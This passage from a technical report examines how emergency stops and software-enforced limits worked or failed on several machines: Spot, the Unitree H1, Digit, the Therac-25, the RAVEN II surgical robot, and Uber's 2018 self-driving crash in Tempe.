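Spot also has a wired way to cut motor power. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes a loop between two pins on each of the robot's equipment ports. If the loop opens, the robot immediately cuts power to all its motors, and if it is standing, it falls. A developer could connect a stop button to this loop. The button would work even if the policy's computer or the network failed, so it would depend less on software than Spot's sitting stop does.

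Boston Dynamics calls the emergency-stop service "software-implemented" and gives no performance level for it. In a data sheet, the company says that Spot's emergency stop meets ISO 13850, a standard for designing emergency stops, but this claim may not cover the software service. The company's *Source code for bosdyn.client.power* (2023) refers to a separate safety stop and includes an error message for robots without the hardware for it, so some Spots do not have this function.

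Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) specifies a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, as the safety-related stop for a Spot with an arm on its back. The stop can take up to 200 milliseconds to respond. On flat ground the body then lowers and the arm collapses, but on a slope or stairs the robot may tip over. The company tells operators to leave at least 1.2 m of space in front and behind, and 2 m to each side.

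Spot's arm is designed to go limp because a stiff arm could flail during the fall or prop the robot up in an unstable position. With the arm, Spot weighs 40.5 kg, so a drop of 0.4 m would release about 160 joules. A crash onto a hard floor can subject the body to a shock of up to 180 times the acceleration of gravity, according to Boston Dynamics' *Guidelines for Robust Payload Design*.

Users can set the maximum speed of Spot's hand to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, but the manual warns that the arm may briefly go faster when the robot moves suddenly to keep its balance. A strict speed limit on the whole body could block the movement that prevents a fall.

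The arm's torque limits are more independent. Software caps the three strongest joints at 90 Nm each, and clutches in every arm joint except the gripper slip if the torque gets too high. A torque of 90 Nm produces a force of about 91 newtons at the arm's full reach of 985 mm, and 300 newtons at 300 mm. A separate software limiter reduces forces that could tip the robot over, but Boston Dynamics says this is not a safety function.

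### The Unitree H1 videos

Two videos from 2025 show a Unitree H1, a humanoid meant to balance on the floor, moving while it hangs from a support. The H1, which was also used in the safety-filter tests, is about 1.8 m tall and weighs 47 kg.

In the first video, from May, an H1 in a Chinese factory thrashes while suspended from a crane. It nearly injured two handlers, according to Particle.news' *Unitree H1 Robot Malfunctions in Viral Video, Raising Safety Concerns*. Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* cites unnamed engineers and robotics experts who said the robot had been tethered by its head and its balance program did not account for the tether. They thought the robot kept trying to correct for the pull as if it were constantly falling. Particle.news also mentions coding errors as a possible cause and reports that Unitree had not commented.

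Cix Liv, whose team was developing remotely piloted fighting robots, posted the second video. In it, the robot flails, knocks over equipment and brings down the crane supporting it, according to Dynamic Business. Liv explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", as quoted in VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*.

| | First video | Second video |
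|---|---|---|
| Reported cause | A tether that the balance program did not account for, or a coding error | A full-body policy that ran with the feet off the ground |
| Who gave the explanation | Unnamed experts | Liv, who was handling the robot |
| What remains unconfirmed | The cause, and which limits were active | Which limits were active, and why they did not stop the movement |

Liv's account is the stronger evidence because Liv's team ran the policy, though it is only a short social media post. The account is also physically plausible. When a robot stands on the floor, pushing with a foot changes its body's tilt. In the air, the same leg movement swings the body unpredictably or barely moves it, so the policy keeps receiving a tilt error and commands further corrections. These corrections shake the robot on its support and create new errors.

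Neither explanation identifies a lower-level limit that was missing or too high. The H1 may have had working torque limits that were too high to prevent this, since the torque a robot needs to support its weight can make an unloaded leg kick very fast. New Atlas reports a peak torque of 360 Nm for the H1's joint motors. (Fox News reports 365 pound-feet, or about 495 Nm, possibly because of a mix-up of units.) If a hanging leg has an inertia of 1 kg m² about the hip, even 90 Nm would bring it to 10 rad/s in 0.11 seconds. A foot 0.8 m from the hip would then be moving at 8 m/s.

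A speed limit would help more, but it can't be very low. At the H1's top running speed of 3.3 m/s, a leg 0.8 m long has to swing at more than 4 rad/s to keep the foot from sliding on the ground.

It would be better to check that the feet are carrying the robot's weight before a balance policy starts. During movement, the check has to allow for moments when both feet leave the ground. A jump that raises the body by 0.2 m lasts 0.4 seconds, so the check might wait half a second before stopping the policy. A free leg can kick several times in that time, so the robot would also need a lower speed limit when its feet are unloaded.

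Cutting power at once is clearly best only when the robot is hanging from a support that can hold its weight. A stop that first tries to sit the robot down could keep its legs thrashing, because sitting depends on contact with the floor. A robot regularly tested on a crane therefore needs a separate stop setting for that use.

With Unitree's robots, avoiding this mistake sometimes depends on the user remembering an instruction rather than on software. InDro Robotics' *Safety Instructions* for the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot, tell users not to lift it after switching it on, because it might move unexpectedly and damage itself.

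### Digit's kneeling stop

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop as a functional safety measure. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with this controller failed, which created a new danger.

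A later version of Digit had a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the robot's safety controller included functions at performance level d. Agility also added a safety protocol for the robot's internal network. The protocol carries emergency-stop signals and sensor readings, according to an Agility Robotics press release.

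Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called the robot's design for work close to people an industry milestone. The robot looks for people and responds by moving out of their way, stopping or lowering itself to a seated position. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

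An NVIDIA IGX Thor computer on the robot detects people using data from several vision sensors. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. To kneel, the robot still needs working legs and a program that can keep it balanced on the way down. A buyer should ask which controller commands the descent, and whether a separate one can complete it if the normal balance program crashes.

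Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a fall would release less energy, and it can put the robot in a position where it stays up without power. But kneeling takes time. Suppose a person walks towards a 1.8 m robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect the person and 2 seconds to kneel. The person covers 3.5 m in that time. The robot therefore has to detect them about 5.3 m away to finish kneeling before they come within 1.8 m, where it could hit them if it toppled.

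A person who comes around a corner 2 m away could reach the robot in 1.25 seconds, before it finishes kneeling. These figures are illustrative, not Agility's, but they show why a robot may need to slow down before a blind corner. Standing still may sometimes be safer than starting to kneel.

This system was still awaiting certification when NVIDIA described its work with Agility. The two companies planned to use an NVIDIA inspection laboratory to check the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards, including ISO 13849, "before final third-party certification". Because the robot uses AI to detect people, the assessment has to cover how often the AI misses someone as well as how often the computer fails.

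Digit already had a narrower approval. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* reports that a test laboratory recognized by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, approved the robot on one customer's production line. The company also says it built Digit to comply with ISO 10218 and five other standards. Neither is a certification that Digit 5 will detect a person and kneel in time.

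### ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that need powered corrections to stay upright. It covers both wheeled and legged balancing robots. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, December 2026) reported that international safety standards specifically for humanoids were still in development, and cited a Counterpoint Research projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

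Manufacturers can still use ISO 12100 to assess risks and ISO 13849-1 to grade a safety function, but a standard for balancing robots also has to define an acceptable safe state and how to test it. For a fixed arm, a tester can measure how far each joint travels after a stop command. A humanoid's stopping distance depends on its speed, the floor, its load and which foot is on the ground, and it may fall in any direction.

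The test also has to include faults, because a kneeling stop that works in every normal trial could still fail when a knee motor overheats or the battery disconnects. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Recent research themes included fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls.

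### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in US federal court in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times the pain threshold, which he estimated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

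The complaint also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure had weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Figure said that the allegations were false and that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

These figures are one side's allegations. The comparison with pain is also imprecise because it doesn't specify the body part or type of contact. Twenty times the ISO limit for sustained contact would be 1,300 newtons on the face but 4,400 on the thigh. An independent test would need to record the robot's speed, its pose, the measuring device and which limits were active. Those details would show whether a lower speed setting could solve the problem or the robot needed a different arm.

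### Safety controllers, soft bodies and distance

Developers disagree about how to protect people from a robot that can fall. Agility wants a safety system that brings the robot to a stop or a seated position under control. Its customers want robots that can work near people. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kg), so cutting its power could drop a heavy load as well as the robot.

The Italian company Generative Bionics also uses independent safety-critical control. Its Gene.01 humanoid has a skin that senses force, contact and nearby objects, which could detect a person the cameras miss. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

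A separate safety controller can keep running if the policy crashes, but it has to use the same legs. If a knee motor fails or the battery disconnects, both controllers may be unable to lower the robot. Designers can reduce this risk with joints that resist movement when unpowered, so the legs fold slowly. They could also add a small backup battery for the descent.

Other developers rely more on a light, soft body. 1X, for example, makes NEO, a home humanoid that weighs about 30 kg and has tendon-driven joints and a soft covering. Low weight and padding still work when the software crashes, which is a strong argument for using them in a home, where children and pets may be close to the robot.

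Even a 30 kg robot releases about 206 joules when its centre of mass drops 0.7 m. In the earlier example of a robot falling on someone's chest, padding with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre would lower the peak force from about 2,100 to 870 newtons, which is still three times the limit, and would have to compress by about 175 mm. A light robot therefore also needs a way to come down slowly, or a body low enough that it cannot fall far.

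Boston Dynamics' manual for Spot's arm excludes work that involves physical interaction with people, though it allows for bystanders occasionally sharing the space. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) states that the robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation specifies. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, a guide to using a mapping device on Spot, advises people to stay at least 2 m away.

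Keeping people at a distance protects them even if the robot falls badly, and a factory can enforce that distance with fences and safety-rated scanners. But it takes up space. A zone with a 2 m radius around a single point covers almost 13 m² of floor, and it moves with the robot. On stairs, the zone has to extend further down the stairs because a falling robot can slide or tumble.

In factories, keeping people at a distance is the most dependable protection until an independent body has certified a controlled descent. Having the robot sit before it loses power also reduces the damage from ordinary faults. A home robot cannot rely on distance, so it needs a light body and a controlled descent. Its maker should test that descent with a failed motor and a dead battery as well as with a crashed policy.

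## Therac-25 and RAVEN II: machines whose limits depended on software

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could injure a patient faster than anyone could press a stop button. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker had replaced older hardware protections with software. RAVEN II, a surgical research robot, has a separate safety processor, and researchers injected faults into its software to test which ones its protections would stop. Both machines relied on software to catch software errors, though neither ran a learned policy.

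### The Therac-25 and its turntable

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. A computer-controlled turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each:

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam over the treatment area | 5 to 25 million electronvolts, low current |
| X-ray | A target that turns electrons into X-rays, and a flattener that evens them out | 25 million electronvolts, about 100 times the current |
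| Field light | A mirror and a lamp for aiming | None |

X-ray treatment needs the high current because the flattener absorbs much of the beam. The essential limit was therefore that the high current must never be on unless the target and flattener are in place.

The earlier Therac-20 enforced its limits in hardware. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR had built it by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one. They kept that machine's interlocks (devices that block an action unless a condition is met) and its independent circuits for monitoring the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware protections. Three switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer,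 and software controlled whether the beam could turn on.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either figure.

### An edit within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient's prescription called for electrons. This was a common slip, and the operator quickly corrected it. The correction set off the following sequence:

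1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete.
2. One routine read the mode, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were over.
4. The magnet routine should have noticed the edit. However, it looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag after the first of several delays.
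5. Another routine, running at the same time, read the new mode and set the turntable for electrons.
6. The magnet routine finished. Data entry was still marked as complete, so the program went ahead without reloading the beam settings.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays, and no part of the software checked them against the turntable position.

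The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads on an area about a centimetre across. The machine shut off the beam only after about 0.3 seconds, because the software required three high readings in a row. If the beam delivered 16,500 rads evenly over that time, the dose passed 180 rads after about 3 milliseconds.

The radiation also overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave a falsely low reading. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose. Three weeks after the first accident, the same error fatally injured a second patient in Tyler.

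A different error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program checked the turntable only if a certain variable was not zero. The program added 1 to this variable on every pass, but stored it in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position. If the routine ran once in each of the program's 0.1-second cycles, it skipped the check about every 26 seconds.

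### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same error on a Therac-20 used for teaching. Fuses and circuit breakers on that machine tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started, then did not trip for months. Borger found that the students were editing treatment settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the error found in Tyler.

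On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance because independent circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on. The circuits could do this because they didn't rely on the program's record of the machine's state.

The circuits also hid the error. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know this until after the accidents. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, so software used safely for years can become dangerous in a new machine. The same can happen when a laboratory moves a robot policy to an arm with fewer built-in limits. Engineers should therefore record every time a lower layer corrects or blocks a command, and look for the cause before removing that layer.

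### Why the missing interlock is only part of the explanation

Leveson and Turner warn against attributing the accidents to one cause, whether a software error or a missing interlock. They list four contributing factors: weak follow-up of incidents, overconfidence in software, poor software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, and it is impossible to tell which errors caused the first three.

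Weak incident reporting let the errors harm patients for longer. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied that it could not. When staff in Yakima reported a suspicious burn in early 1986, the company wrote that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then AECL had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries.

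The company also overestimated how much a repair had improved safety. It suspected that a faulty switch had caused the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce the fault. It then claimed that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The medical physicist in Yakima later cited this figure as one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose.

Therac-25 operators learned to ignore warnings because the machine gave so many. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could restart treatment with the "P" key up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

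Some users had wanted more hardware protection. The clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to check the current in the electron gun, which AECL called redundant. In 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and a Canadian regulator asked AECL to install one. The company did not do so until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian counterpart had told it to advise against routine use of the machine, in February 1987. The final plan for correcting the Therac-25 included these protections:

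| Protection | Faults it covers |
|---|---|
| A circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse | An excessive beam from almost any cause, but only after the first pulse |
| A separate position sensor on the turntable, and a block on the beam in the field-light position | A turntable in the wrong place, as in Yakima in 1987 |
| An interlock between the bending magnet and the turntable | An X-ray beam without its target and flattener, as in Tyler |

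The position sensor alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because the turntable was in a permitted position and the beam settings were wrong. An independent check has to cover dangerous combinations of turntable position and beam settings.

An interlock can also be less independent of software than it seems. Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that software often controlled the hardware interlocks that remained in other industries. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written about thirty years after the accidents, describes the same problem.

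### RAVEN II's control chain

Leveson was also part of the team that tested RAVEN II, an open-source robot for research on remote surgery. Its two arms hold surgical instruments, and cables driven by motors move the joints. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, describe how a movement passes from the surgeon to the motors:

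1. The surgeon's console sends the desired instrument position and the state of a foot pedal over a network.
2. The control software calculates a current for each motor, 1,000 times a second.
3. A function in the same program, `overdriveDetect`, checks whether any current exceeds a safe limit.
4. The program packs the commands into messages for a set of USB interface boards.
5. The boards pass the commands to the motor controllers, which drive the motors.

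A separate safety processor controls the brakes but does not receive the motor commands. The control software sends it a heartbeat, a signal that keeps switching on and off to show that the program is running. If `overdriveDetect` finds an excessive current, the software stops the heartbeat, and the safety processor puts the robot into an emergency stop. The processor also applies the brakes when the surgeon releases the pedal.

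Like other watchdogs, this arrangement handles a crash well. But the current limit is in the control software, so anyone who edits that software can change the limit.

### What the injected faults did

Alemzadeh and colleagues tested these protections by fault injection, which means putting errors into a working system on purpose. They replayed a recorded surgical movement and changed values at 25 places in 13 software functions, covering 45 scenarios in 2,146 experiments. Most injections had no visible effect, or stopped the system before it had logged the full result. The researchers therefore repeated selected faults by hand, in 368 further injections. These examples show which faults got through:

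| Injected fault | What the robot did | Did a check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong motor positions in the software's estimate | Went into an emergency stop | Yes, the current check |
| Impossible instrument positions from the console | Made small jumps or stopped | Only if a current passed the limit |
| Motor speed repeatedly replaced by zero | Overshot during start-up and hit the floor of the surgical field | No |
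| Motor commands replaced by a constant value | Both arms jumped and their cables broke | No |
| Random commands in the messages to the USB boards | The arms jumped and cables broke | Too late to save the cables |

Of the 23 scenarios that corrupted the console's input or the control calculations, six caused unintended movement, a collision or cable damage. The current check caught nine, three had no effect, and four left the robot harmlessly stuck. These add up to 22, so the paper doesn't account for one scenario.

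The researchers chose which faults to inject and did not estimate how often each would occur in use, so the counts are not failure rates. They repeated the most destructive faults only a few times because each broken cable took almost an hour to repair. They injected the constant motor command only once, but a single run is enough to show that the protections can miss a fault.

A current limit cannot detect every dangerous movement. In the speed fault, the software reads a speed of zero, so the controller applies no damping and the joint can overshoot even though every current is within the limit. That would explain the collision during start-up, a phase that had no monitoring of its own.

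### Faults that arise after a check

The researchers corrupted the messages to the USB boards after the check on motor current had already run. Suppose the limit is 500 units and the control software calculates a command of 100, which passes the check. If a fault in the next function then changes the command to 2,000, the motor receives 2,000. The check found nothing wrong, so the heartbeat continues and the safety processor leaves the brakes off.

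A check protects only against faults that arise before it in the chain. A stricter limit of 200 would not have helped in this example, because the check never received the value of 2,000. Similarly, clipping a robot policy's output does not help if a later program converts degrees to radians incorrectly. The last check therefore needs to come after the last step that can change a command, or measure what the motor does.

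The heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that its commands are right. The communication time-outs on research arms have the same weakness. Sending the heartbeat more often would reveal a crash sooner but would still not reveal a wrong command.

In *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2017), Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem again on a real RAVEN II. After the software's safety checks had run, they replaced the command to a shoulder motor with a constant, permitted value for 300 milliseconds every 8 seconds. During the fault, the arm fell behind the surgeon's movements. When the fault ended, the controller applied a large torque to catch up, and the arm jumped. If the instrument should have been moving at 20 mm/s, for example, it would have had 6 mm to make up.

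The arm jumped four times, and the robot stopped only at the last jump. By then the fault had caused the controller to calculate a command above the limit, and the check responded to that command rather than to the fault itself.

### What the researchers proposed

RAVEN's original specification required the safety processor to monitor the hardware through feedback from the motors and brakes. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the robot they tested had no such feedback, no hardware check for unsafe motor commands and no monitoring of the USB boards. They called for separate software and hardware monitoring of the boards. With motor feedback as well, the safety processor could apply the brakes when an arm moved too fast, even if the heartbeat continued. Universal Robots' dual-channel safety controller applies the same principle by using its own measurements of the joints.

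More checks would also cause more stops, and a stop during an operation can harm the patient. In 17 of the RAVEN scenarios, the robot became unresponsive, mostly after faults in communication with the boards or the safety processor. In one of them, the software wrongly detected an emergency stop from the safety processor and stopped sending its own heartbeat signal, which triggered a real emergency stop.

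Alemzadeh and colleagues also reviewed FDA reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. After 488 of the 536 system errors during procedures, the team restarted the robot, switched to another surgical method or rescheduled. In one case, repeated errors about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation forced the team to switch to open surgery. A surgical robot therefore needs both a reliable way to stop and a way to withdraw its instruments afterwards.

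### Monitors built since

*Data-driven resiliency assessment of medical cyber-physical systems* (Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a program that uses a model of the robot to calculate what each command would do and flags dangerous ones before the robot carries them out. The program can catch a command that is within the current limit but would still cause a jump. But if it checks commands before the final message is assembled, it cannot detect an error in that message.

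Li and colleagues instead ran a simulated robot alongside the real one and sent the surgeon's commands to both. If the real and simulated instruments were more than 3 mm apart, the surgeon felt a force through the hand controls. This comparison can reveal a fault anywhere between the control software and the motors, because it uses the real robot's measured position. However, the two positions differed by 2.43 ± 1.72 mm in a test without faults, so ordinary modelling errors could also trigger the warning. The force is also only a warning, and a jump lasts a few milliseconds, much less time than the surgeon needs to release the pedal.

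*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) takes the surgical task into account because a movement that is safe in one step may be dangerous in another. Its tests injected faults into a simulated RAVEN II while the robot moved blocks.

Learned surgical policies have revived the question of where to put the check. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes two protections for a policy that sews up wounds in simulation. One compares the predictions of several networks and returns control to the surgeon when the uncertainty is too high. The other is a safety filter that keeps commands within a defined region even if the first protection fails. Both act before the command reaches the robot's controller, so on a real robot, a fault downstream of both could still produce the kind of jump seen on RAVEN II.

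Monitors that use measurements of the robot's behaviour can detect such faults. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) trains a monitor only on successful attempts so that it can detect when a task departs from its usual course. In *RoboAssist* (2026), which describes a humanoid that assists surgeons, a supervisor program stops the robot if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent oscillation. The stop overrides all other commands until someone or something outside the program clears it. Both monitors can respond only after the robot has begun to behave abnormally.

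In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a robot for removing kidney tumours has a protection that does not depend on software. An assistant holds the power cable for the electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Unplugging the cable stops the current immediately, whatever the program commands. The assistant can also make the arms reject outside commands and hold still. These interventions may be quick enough for a slow cut if the assistant is paying attention, but they would have been far too slow for the Therac-25, which could deliver a fatal dose in 0.3 seconds.

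## Uber's 2018 crash: a braking limit in the planning software

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system and put an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Whereas the Therac-25 injured patients because it lacked a protection, the Uber car had braking limits that worked as designed and kept it from braking hard after its software had recognized the danger.

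### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
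|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
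| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognized an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed a little before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

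The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not detect that she was walking across the road, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the next lane.

By the final figure, the software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Some accounts say 1.3 seconds, which comes from the preliminary findings that Fortune (2018) reported. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, still uses the earlier figure.

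### One second without braking

The planning software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. On that road the car could brake at about 9 m/s². In an emergency, the program went through these steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time but received no alert.
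2. If the hazard remained and braking within both caps could still prevent a collision, it braked as hard as the caps allowed.
3. If braking within the caps could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. By comparison, the jerk limit on a Franka Research 3 lets its hand reach a deceleration of 9 m/s² in 2 milliseconds.

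From 43 mph, the car needed about 40 m to stop within both caps, but only 21 m with full braking. The program could therefore brake less for a closer obstacle. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 41 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it. The car can stop within the caps, so the program brakes. If the obstacle appears at 39 m, the program waits one second while the car travels 19 m. The car can't stop in the remaining 20 m even with full braking, so the program only slows it gradually.

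When the program recognized the emergency in Tempe, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. The table gives rough estimates of its speed there if it had started braking at once from a steady 43.2 mph:

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk capped at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk capped at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
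| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops just short |

Brakes take time to respond. With a 0.2-second delay, full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph, and an impact at that speed has roughly an eighth of the energy of one at 39 mph. When the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, full braking could have cut the speed by only about 4 mph.

### False alarms and harsh braking

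Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it was concerned that the software, which was still in development, would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB does not say whether hard braking caused any of these.

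Comfort was another consideration. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software more often brakes hard when it doesn't need to, which makes the ride less comfortable.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system under development. But Uber combined this with a rule against emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and the NTSB concluded that this rule made testing on public roads more dangerous.

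*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) presents the crash as a poorly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed. Waiting a second may improve the software's estimate of what is ahead, but at 43 mph it uses up 19 m of the distance available for braking. Braking moderately while checking would have been safer. A deceleration of 3 m/s² removes almost 7 mph in one second, and if the alarm is false, passengers feel only firm braking.

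A limit meant to make motion gentle can therefore block an action needed for safety. Comfort limits should apply to ordinary driving but not to emergency actions, which need their own limits based on what the tyres and brakes can do. The same problem can occur on a robot arm if a stop command has to pass through the rate limiter that smooths the policy's movements.

### The Volvo's own emergency braking

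The XC90 came with City Safety, which can detect pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. Uber's system switched City Safety off whenever the computer drove. Franka arms had a similar conflict before system image 5.10, when users could not combine certified limits on the hand with research control.

| | Uber's braking limits | Volvo's emergency braking |
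|---|---|---|
| Where they run | Uber's planning software | The car's factory-fitted systems |
| Who could change them | Uber's engineers | Volvo, which let Uber's system switch its braking off |
| What happens in an emergency | A one-second delay, then capped braking or a gradual slowdown | A warning, then automatic braking |
| Do they work if the planning software misjudges a hazard? | No | Yes, if switched on |

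*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, mentions only that emergency braking was disabled. This combines two decisions by Uber, to restrict its own software's braking and to switch off Volvo's. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons for switching off Volvo's braking. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

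Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 0.7 m in an extra half second.

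Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system was allowed to do.

The simulation is probably a best case because it assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed the NTSB lists for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

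### When two safety systems disagree

Uber and Volvo's concern was legitimate because two independent safety systems can be dangerous if they give opposite commands. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an air traffic controller told the crew of one aircraft to descend. Seven seconds later, that aircraft's collision avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the other aircraft's system issued a command to descend. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

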